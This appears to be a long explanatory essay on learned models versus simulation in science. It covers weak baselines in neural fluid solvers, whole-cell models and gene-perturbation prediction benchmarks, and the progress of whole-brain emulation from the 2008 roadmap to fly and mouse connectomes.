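McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how many published speed-ups came from fair comparisons. In a search that ended in April 2023, they looked through the publications of researchers they knew in the field and every article that cited either of two key papers. Of the 358 candidates they found, 82 used a network to solve an equation from fluid mechanics or a related area and compared its speed or the computation it needed with a standard solver's. The search excluded weather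 and climate models, and physics-informed networks, which specialists already knew to be slower than standard solvers at this task.

Of the 82 articles, 76 reported that the learned solver outperformed the standard one. McGreivy and Hakim called a comparison fair if the two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time and the standard solver was efficient for that equation. The first condition matters because nearly any solver runs faster if its user accepts more error. By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller speed-ups, such as 2 or 4 times. Every claim of a speed-up of 10,000 times or more relied on a weak baseline.

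Judging whether a solver is efficient takes expertise, and experts can disagree. McGreivy and Hakim therefore emailed the articles' authors and got 15 replies. Seven agreed with them, six disagreed and two added information. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their verdicts as a result. They also reran problems from ten of the articles with better standard solvers, which beat the network in seven cases.

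The published record probably also leaves out many failures. Of the 76 articles in which the network outperformed a standard solver, 80% compared the two speeds in the abstract. Of 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their method was slower, only 8% did.

### One speed-up at equal accuracy

The Fourier neural operator's 440-fold speed-up shrank once Huang and colleagues counted the network's training. The speed-up also depended heavily on the baseline, a standard solver using a grid of 256 by 256 points, which made it far more accurate than the network.

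McGreivy and Hakim instead used discontinuous Galerkin, which describes the flow inside each grid cell with a smooth curved surface rather than a single value. Because each cell carries more information, a 7-by-7 grid was enough to match the network's accuracy. With eight numbers per cell, the solver tracked 392 numbers for each flow quantity, compared with 65,536 on the original grid. The network was then only 7 times faster, even though it ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop.

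The network's remaining sevenfold speed advantage disappears once training time is counted. The network takes 0.005 seconds per query, and the better solver takes about 0.035 seconds. The solver would finish the original application's 30,000 queries in about 18 minutes, while the network needed about 12 hours, nearly all of it for training. The network would break even only after about 1.4 million queries.

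In other cases the network did worse than a standard solver even without counting its training. DeepONet, another well-known design, had appeared to be 24 times faster than a standard solver on the advection equation, but a better solver with only 13 grid cells was about 10 times faster than DeepONet. In 2021 Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google, who later built the hybrid weather model NeuralGCM, reported that a solver with learned components was 40 to 80 times faster than a standard one on two-dimensional flow. The Google researchers later found that a more efficient standard solver outperformed a similar learned one.

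### Harder flows

Johannes Brandstetter, who had helped develop one of the ten re-tested solvers, responded in a 2025 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He accepted that fair comparison was a problem and argued that the field needs harder benchmarks. Standard methods are close to their best on a smooth two-dimensional flow in a square box, so such a flow is a poor test of whether learning offers an advantage.

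*Breakeven complexity* gives this reply some support. It compared learned surrogates with numerical solvers at equal accuracy, as McGreivy and Hakim require, and found that the surrogates made up for their up-front computation far sooner on flow past several obstacles than on textbook flows.

Engineers face even harder problems, such as predicting the air flow around a car from its shape. In 2025 Brandstetter and colleagues published AB-UPT, a network that does this. The largest simulations it learned from had more than 100 million grid cells. It trains in under a day on one graphics processor and gives an answer in seconds, which could save a designer comparing thousands of similar car bodies a lot of computation. However, its developers mainly compared it with other learned models, so it is unclear how it would compare with a less compute-intensive simulation of equal accuracy.

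Even physics-informed networks have proved useful, for a problem that standard solvers handle badly and where speed hardly matters. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities used them to find new *unstable singularities*, solutions of fluid equations in which some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. A solver that steps forward in time has trouble finding these because even a tiny error pushes it away from the solution. A network that represents the whole solution at once doesn't have this problem, and the team reduced the network's errors almost to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

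The review shows that networks had little room to reduce computing time on the simple equations most articles used, because numerical analysts had already spent decades finding fast and accurate methods for those equations. It therefore doesn't show that networks are bad at fluid mechanics.

### Simulating a whole cell

Nobody has a solver for a living cell that is accurate and takes little compute. A *whole-cell model* comes closest. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes the purpose of these models as simulating how the state of an entire cell changes over time, based on the physical and chemical interactions inside the cell and with its surroundings.

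Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford University published the first such model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The team divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down sugar, and wrote a separate model for each. The program ran all 28 for one second of cell time, combined their effects on the shared pool of molecules, and repeated. To set the constants, the team collected more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. One run simulated about 9 hours of cell time, ending when the cell divided, and took about 10 hours to compute. When the team switched off each gene in turn, the model correctly predicted in 79% of cases whether the cell could live without it.

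Later work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made by stripping a natural genome down to 493 genes. In 2022 Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a model of its chemical reactions over a full cell cycle of about 105 minutes. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that annotation or experiment supported 98% of the enzyme reactions in its metabolic network. The model treats abundant molecules as smoothly changing concentrations and simulates the reactions of rare ones, such as the few copies of each gene's RNA, as individual random events. In the model, shortages that arise during the cycle slow gene transcription and protein production.

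That version treated the cell as well mixed for the full cycle and tracked the positions of molecules for only 20 minutes of cell time. In 2025 the group extended the three-dimensional version to the whole cycle, including cell division. Each run took several days on graphics processors.

All of these models track reactions rather than atoms. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of JCVI-syn3A built for molecular dynamics. Even with a simplified force field, in which one particle stands for several atoms, the cell needed more than half a billion particles. Such force fields allow steps of about 20 femtoseconds, so simulating one cell cycle would take about 3 × 10^17 steps, 600,000 times as many as Anton's millisecond run on a single small protein. A 2026 model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models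 with Bentopy* is only half as wide as the real cell, to keep the computation manageable, but still contains 7,193 proteins. For now, models like these can show how crowded a cell is but can't follow it through a full cell cycle.

The other obstacle is missing knowledge, which faster computers would not supply. When researchers made the first version of the minimal cell, they could not assign a specific function to 149 of its genes (about 31%), or even a broad category to 79 of those, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* still lists 91 of JCVI-syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. The cell needs most of its genes to grow normally, so a model that leaves some of them out is missing processes the cell depends on. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody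 has measured most of the reaction rates that a simulation would need.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Learned models avoid this by starting from measurements of whole cells. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene up or down in each cell, then count the RNA copies the cell makes from all its genes. A model that could predict these counts would let them search far more genes, drugs and cell types than they could test.

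Several groups built *foundation models*, large networks trained on general data and then adapted to a task, for this purpose. They trained the networks on data from millions of cells, most of them unaltered. They hoped a network would learn how genes depend on each other, much as a language model learns how words do.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA. Their first test used a dataset in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together in K562 leukaemia cells. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

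The main baseline was an addition. For genes A and B, it predicts

expression with both = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither

on a logarithmic scale. If A raises some third gene by 2 units and B raises it by 1, the prediction is that both together raise it by 3. The rule uses no data on pairs at all, but all seven networks had substantially larger errors. One reason is that addition is usually about right. The researchers found 5,035 statistically clear departures from it among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%.

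Those departures are the cases that interest biologists, and the additive rule can never predict them, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the networks could identify them. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

The other test was to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in the training data. It used three datasets from two kinds of cell, each with between 24 and 210 such genes. No deep network consistently beat a simple linear model, or a baseline that always predicted the average response to the gene alterations in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Pre-training on millions of unaltered cells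 added little, but even a modest amount of data on altered cells helped.

Wong, Hill and Moccia also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep networks (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *Systema* compared methods on ten datasets and found that averages did about as well as three established models.

### The dispute over scoring

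Some developers of these models replied that the tests used the wrong scores. Henry Miller and colleagues argued in 2025 that deep models beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated metrics. To see how a score can mislead, suppose that altering a gene changes 20 of 1,000 measured genes by 1 unit each. A baseline that predicts no change has a total squared error of 20. A network that predicts all 20 changes exactly, but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 genes, has a squared error of about 39, so it scores worse than the baseline despite predicting every real change. Miller and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the genes that respond most.

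This is a fair criticism of average error as a score, but it explains only part of the result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated the pair test on the genes that changed most, and with a correlation score, and the additive rule still outperformed the networks. Scores can also overstate how well the networks predict. Altered cells often differ from untreated ones in similar ways whichever gene was altered, for example because they are under stress. A model can score well by learning only this shared shift, not the effects of particular genes, and *Systema* was designed to remove that advantage.

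*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the score to fit the intended use. Ranking the right genes at the top of a list may be enough for finding drug targets, but replacing an experiment also requires predicting the sizes of the changes.

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public test similar to the CASP protein contest. Teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. The scoring did not penalize entries for doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams ignored average error and worked on the other two scores. One of those scores rose when a team simply scaled up its predicted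 changes. The winning team, from BioMap Research, found that purely learned approaches did not reliably beat statistical ones, so it gave its network simple statistics as inputs, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

### More data on altered cells

The 2026 contest was harder. Arc ran experiments on six new cell lines but gave teams only measurements of the unaltered cells and a list of genes (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The final test covered 300 genes in three of the lines. But teams could use their own data, and public experiments in other cell lines already covered nearly all of them, so the task was mainly to predict how a known response would differ in a new cell line.

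The leading teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them, according to 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The third-placed team, from the drug company Xaira, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but even it combined the model's output with earlier experiments and corrected it statistically. The sequencing company Illumina won with a combined score of 0.44 and credits its own collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines (Illumina, 2026). Two independent researchers with no laboratory or foundation model came second with 0.33, having cleaned and merged 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The next five teams were within 0.02 of them. With only one winner, it's hard to separate the effect of Illumina's data from that of its methods, but its lead is what one would expect if data were the main shortage.

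In December 2026, a learned model clearly outperformed the simple baseline of predicting the average response. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind language model trained on data from 564 million cells. The researchers then fine-tuned it on responses to 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other interventions in 235 cell lines. They trained it to predict only how each response differs from the average, so it could not do well by relearning the average. Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

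Its lead was smaller on the task the earlier networks had failed at. For unseen genes in four cell lines, its predictions had correlations of 0.45 to 0.60 with the measured responses, compared with 0.34 to 0.56 for the average. On the stem cells from the 2025 contest, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.11. The main comparison also used the average as its baseline for gene pairs, instead of the additive rule that had beaten the older models.

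The 2025 finding that deep networks can't beat simple baselines no longer holds in general, though it was right about the models of its time. Whole-cell simulation lacked data on the functions and reaction rates of many genes, and the early networks lacked examples of altered cells. The examples are easier to get, because a laboratory can alter thousands of genes in one experiment without knowing what any of them does. CellGemma's developers also used it to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can target. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds it ranked highly did this and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, but the effect varied between cell lines.

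## Whole-brain emulation: the 2008 roadmap and progress since

People who model whole cells lack measurements and computing power, and people who want to simulate a brain have the same problems on a far larger scale. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that mostly signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons influence each other at synapses, contact points where one cell releases chemicals that make the next more or less likely to spike. The brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion of them. A *whole-brain emulation* would have to reproduce a particular brain's internal dynamics as well as its behaviour.

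In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop on what it would take to build a whole-brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They called it a first draft and listed its main assumptions and uncertainties, which makes it fairly easy to compare the plan with what has happened since.

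### Scan, interpret, simulate

The first step is to scan a dead brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into slices and image each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres, with slices 50 nanometres thick.

Software then has to trace each neuron through the images from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify the type of each cell and estimate quantities such as the strength of each synapse. This produces a database of parts. Finally, a computer simulates all the parts together and connects them to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

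Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks, as long as they knew its parts, their connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, a programmer who writes an emulator for an old games console has to know how its processor carries out each instruction, but not how the games work. Sandberg and Bostrom still expected to need some higher-level knowledge to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

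The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, meaning that below some scale the details stop mattering for the behaviour of the whole. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows without following each atom, but in turbulent flow small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off. Nobody knew in 2008 where the cut-off was, and the question is still open.

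The 2008 roadmap listed 11 possible levels of detail and estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time. The table omits levels 1, 2 and 11 (abstract modules, connections between brain regions, and quantum mechanics), for which the roadmap gave no processing total.

| Level | What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
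| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

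The memory figure for level 4, for example, comes from 10^15 connections at 8 bytes each. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough. The required computation rises ten-million-fold from level 4 to level 6, so the choice of level affects the estimate much more than any error in counting neurons.

The estimate for level 4 still looks reasonable. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of a longer report, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The largest supercomputers now exceed 10^18 operations per second. Memory and the speed of moving data between processors have become tighter limits than arithmetic.

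Sandberg and Bostrom were less accurate about what would cause delays. They thought the most likely limits were computing power and money for large scanning facilities, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Their milestones started with a very simple animal such as a worm, followed by an insect or snail that could learn, a mouse, a larger mammal and a human. By late 2025 nobody had convincingly reached the first milestone.

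### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to simulate brain tissue in detail, was already under way in 2008. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, had started it in 2005 with a supercomputer from IBM. In 2009 he told a TED audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed and at first helped to lead, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

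In 2015, Markram and colleagues published Blue Brain's best-known result, a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped the wiring of that tissue, so the team generated a plausible version. They placed neurons of known shapes at measured densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched experimental measurements. A 2024 version covered 4.2 million neurons and about 14 billion synapses. It reproduced several laboratory results, such as the cortex's response to a touched whisker and the effects of silencing certain cells.

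Critics objected to the invented wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who pointed out that the method produces a possible connectome that is only statistically realistic. They add that many settings of a model can produce the same activity. For example, a neuron with weak synapses and a low spiking threshold can fire as often as one with strong synapses and a high threshold. A match with recorded activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism. The reconstruction also had no body and no task, so nobody could test it on behaviour.

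Many neuroscientists thought a simulation of the human brain was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter to the European Commission that criticised the Human Brain Project's narrow focus and its management. The project replaced its leadership, including Markram, in 2015 and turned toward building shared research tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which the EU had paid €406 million. It had not produced a working simulation of a human brain, but it left a detailed brain atlas, a platform of data and software called EBRAINS, and two types of computer with brain-like circuits. Blue Brain ended in December 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software.

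Neither project was a fair test of the 2008 roadmap, which starts from a scan of a particular brain. Blue Brain had no such scan and used data averaged across many animals instead.

### The worm

No one has yet produced a convincing emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, though it should be the easiest case. It has about 300 neurons, few enough to simulate on an ordinary computer. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its *connectome*, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them, in 1986 after 15 years of work, mostly by hand.

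OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, models a worm from the ion channels in its neurons to the muscles of its body. The simulated worm can crawl. However, researchers have directly measured only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed many of its constants from other animals. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't react to its surroundings.

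BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, closes that loop. Its simulated worm senses food and zigzags toward it. The model covers 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others by group. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of the whole network resembled recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm is partly a learned model, because the team took its wiring from the connectome but fitted the strength of each connection. It also has only one behaviour, whereas real worms sleep, search for mates and learn which smells go with food.

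The connectome has not been enough partly because it leaves out some of the signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release small proteins that reach other cells without a synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes these proteins. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 map combined several animals.

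### The fly

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. The FlyWire consortium published a full connectome of a female's brain in 2024, after about 33 person-years of correcting the automated tracing of its neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it that year to build a model of over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

They used one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. Each neuron has a voltage that incoming spikes push up or down and that otherwise drifts back to its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

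strength = W × (number of synapses between them) × (+1 or −1)

The sign depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others, which an earlier study had predicted from the images. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the team fitted only this number. They set it so that a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fires at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. The other constants came from earlier measurements, and the team did not train the model on any behaviour.

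The model's predictions matched experiments in 91% of the 164 cases the team compared. The team activated taste neurons in the model and checked which other neurons responded, then silenced or activated the same cells in live flies. They did the same for the circuit a fly uses to clean its antennae. The model also predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments supported this. Another group used the model to find two separate ways a walking fly stops.

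This is the best evidence so far for Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that parts and local rules can be enough. A correct response came from the wiring and one fitted number, without anyone programming the model to feed. But most of the tests covered short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, in circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of the chemicals that change a fly's state, such as its hunger.

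Training can supply some of the values that a wiring diagram leaves out. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, about 45,000 neurons, and trained its unknown constants so that it could detect motion in film clips. Its neurons developed many of the responses that biologists had measured in real ones, although the team had not trained it on those measurements. The match depended on having the correct wiring and the correct signs (excitatory or inhibitory) for the synapses.

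In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed, and some people described it as the first uploaded animal. Eon had connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body. The main objection is that separate control software moved the legs. In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, work out the details of each step, and the brain model doesn't include the nerve cord. The video shows that the brain model can select between a few actions in a simulated world, but the whole system is not an emulation of a fly. A better attempt should now be possible, because in 2025 researchers released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord.

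### Mice and human-scale simulations

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team that mapped it had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, so the wiring and activity data come from the same mouse. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of the axons, the fibres that carry signals out of these cells.

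Models of the mouse brain still cover small regions. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its developers adjusted the connections until the firing of each layer matched recordings. A later study found that the model didn't reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers, so matching firing rates had not been enough to identify the right circuit. To fit the currents, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

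Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many, but they don't copy any particular person's brain. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on the K supercomputer, so one second of activity took almost ten minutes. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. That simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

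Both teams used simple model neurons and chose the connections statistically. The Fudan team also fitted its model to a brain scan of a person looking at pictures, and the simulated activity correlated with the scan at 0.75 across the cortex. Such scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so very different circuits could fit the data equally well. These projects show that computers can handle networks of roughly this size, but they give little evidence about whether the networks work like a brain.

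### The cost of a connectome

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Most of the fall came from faster electron microscopes and from software that traces neurons automatically.

Imaging a mouse brain is expensive but feasible. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, its 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10^17 volume elements. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans with 91 beams at once, images about 200 million of these per second once stoppages are included. Twenty such microscopes would therefore need

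5 × 10^17 ÷ (20 × 2 × 10^8) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

Correcting the tracing, known as *proofreading*, has been the larger cost. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single mistake can attach it to the wrong cell. In the mouse cortex data, proofreading the nearby branches of one large neuron's output fibre takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. If every neuron in the mouse brain took that long, proofreading would cost $28 billion, but most of the neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which should be easier. A 2023 report for Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost more than $1 billion, and found that proofreading made up more than 95% of a project's total cost.

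That estimate may already be out of date. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that a new AI system, PATHFINDER, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the same saving applied, the $400 neuron would cost about $5. Another approach is to make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match separated pieces of the same cell. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, found that automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with this method than with single-colour labelling.

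A three-page summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. It uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, which allow about $14 per mouse neuron but only a little over $1 per human neuron.

The human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Wellcome's report estimated that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of total storage worldwide in 2025. Compression could shrink them by up to 128 times while still allowing neurons to be traced, which would make them small enough for the largest data centres to store. The largest human sample imaged at this resolution so far is about one cubic millimetre, and its first release included 104 proofread cells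 out of about 16,000.

### Recording neurons at work

A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs. Researchers need to record living neurons to learn that, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. These recordings usually use a dye or protein that glows when a neuron is active, and they take between 1 and 30 pictures a second. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the recordings miss most of the detail in when neurons spike.

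Mammalian brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in the outer layers of a mouse's brain, but they have no foreseeable way to record all 70 million. They would have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules. Electron microscopy shows few of the relevant molecules. A newer technique swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses, and it can also label particular proteins, but for now it is slower than electron microscopy.

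Zanichelli and colleagues propose to collect complete data on small animals, learn from it how structure determines function, and apply the result to larger brains. If that works, a mouse emulation would depend on a learned approximation of how its parts behave, much as a molecular simulation can take its forces from a neural network. The approximation could be inaccurate, as learned models often are on cases unlike their training data, because mouse neurons may differ from the fly or fish neurons it was trained on.

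### Why fixed synapses cannot learn

When a fly smells an odour just before an electric shock, certain synapses change, and afterwards the fly avoids the odour. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, every connection strength is fixed. The odour and the shock would set off a burst of activity, but once it died away, every neuron would be back in its resting state, and the model would respond to the odour exactly as it had the first time.

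A network with fixed synapses can hold new information only in its ongoing activity, so the information is lost when that activity ends. A human emulation of this kind might remember its childhood and follow a conversation, but form no lasting memory of the conversation.

To learn as the original brain did, an emulation needs the rules by which synapses change. The best-known candidate depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron spikes shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it spikes shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. For a gap of Δt between the two spikes, a common form is

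change in strength = +A exp(−Δt/τ) if the sender spikes first, or −B exp(−Δt/τ) if it spikes second

If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the largest possible change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives 5%.

A modeller would need A, B and τ for every type of synapse, and even then the rule would be incomplete, because synapses also respond to how fast the neurons fire and whether the spikes come in bursts. Chemicals such as dopamine can determine whether a synapse changes. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

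A scan of a dead brain gives at best the strength of each synapse at one moment. To work out the rules by which synapses change, researchers would have to watch the same synapses before, during and after learning, which they can't yet do reliably on a large scale. Guessing the rules could be worse than leaving them out. Under the simplest learning rules, synapses between active neurons strengthen without limit, so an emulation using such a rule could soon overwrite the memories captured in the scan.

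The online summary sets a lower bar for a minimal brain emulation than Sandberg and Bostrom did. The emulation must include nearly all the neurons and several cell types, follow an accurate connectome, and run at the speed of spikes, but it doesn't have to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom required an emulated insect or snail to learn, and they suggested training the animal before the scan to see whether the emulation remembered.

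### Wrong method or too little data

One explanation for the slow progress is that the method is wrong. The best evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Its connectome is 40 years old and computing power was never the main obstacle, but its wiring has turned out to be a poor guide to how signals travel. An emulation may need detail down to single proteins, or there may be no level below which detail can be ignored. A lack of money doesn't seem to fully explain the slow progress either, since the Human Brain Project spent more than half a billion euros.

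The other explanation is that few people have tried and that they lacked the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers had the worm's wiring but not the electrical properties of most of its neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom noted this gap in 2008, and it largely remains. The Human Brain Project spent most of its money on work other than scanning and recording one complete brain. When the fly connectome became available, a very simple model made good predictions in the same year.

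The fly result makes it hard to argue that simulation from wiring is hopeless. For small brains, a shortage of data is probably the better explanation for the limited progress. But accepting that explanation also means partly conceding that the original plan was too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could use a scan to deduce what each neuron does, and listed this as one of the main uncertainties. If researchers must also record every neuron, the plan can work for a worm or a fly but not for a mouse or a human, where nobody can make those recordings.

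A complete set of measurements from one small animal would help decide between the two explanations. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed collecting one for the worm by systematically stimulating its neurons, recording how the others respond, and working out how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. If a model built on such data still behaved unlike a worm, that would be strong evidence that the chosen level of detail was wrong.

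The 2025 report supports the second explanation. Its short summary names "more and higher-quality experimental data" as the main need, ahead of hardware or algorithms. It says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade, and that one such project would probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most. The report is meant to attract people and money to the field, so its estimates may be optimistic. The estimate is plausible for wiring, since several fly connectomes already exist. It is much less certain for the recordings and the rules for learning, both of which a fly emulation would need in order to learn.

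## Learned models of brain activity and behaviour

A wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, so many neuroscientists instead train artificial neural networks on recordings, brain scans or people's choices to predict what a brain or a person will do. Some of these networks are the best predictors available, but they are weaker evidence for learning over simulation than learned weather models are, because most of them had no mature simulation to be compared with.

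### The mouse visual cortex

The MICrONS project recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on such recordings to predict how strongly each neuron will respond to a video.

The network estimates what the mouse can see from its eye position, and takes account of its running speed and pupil size, which are signs of how alert it is. A large shared core then turns the video into visual features. Each neuron has its own position in the visual field and 512 weights, and its predicted response depends on the sum

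w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₁₂f₅₁₂

where each f is the strength of one feature at that position. The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For a new mouse they keep the core fixed and fit only the other parts, which takes far less data.

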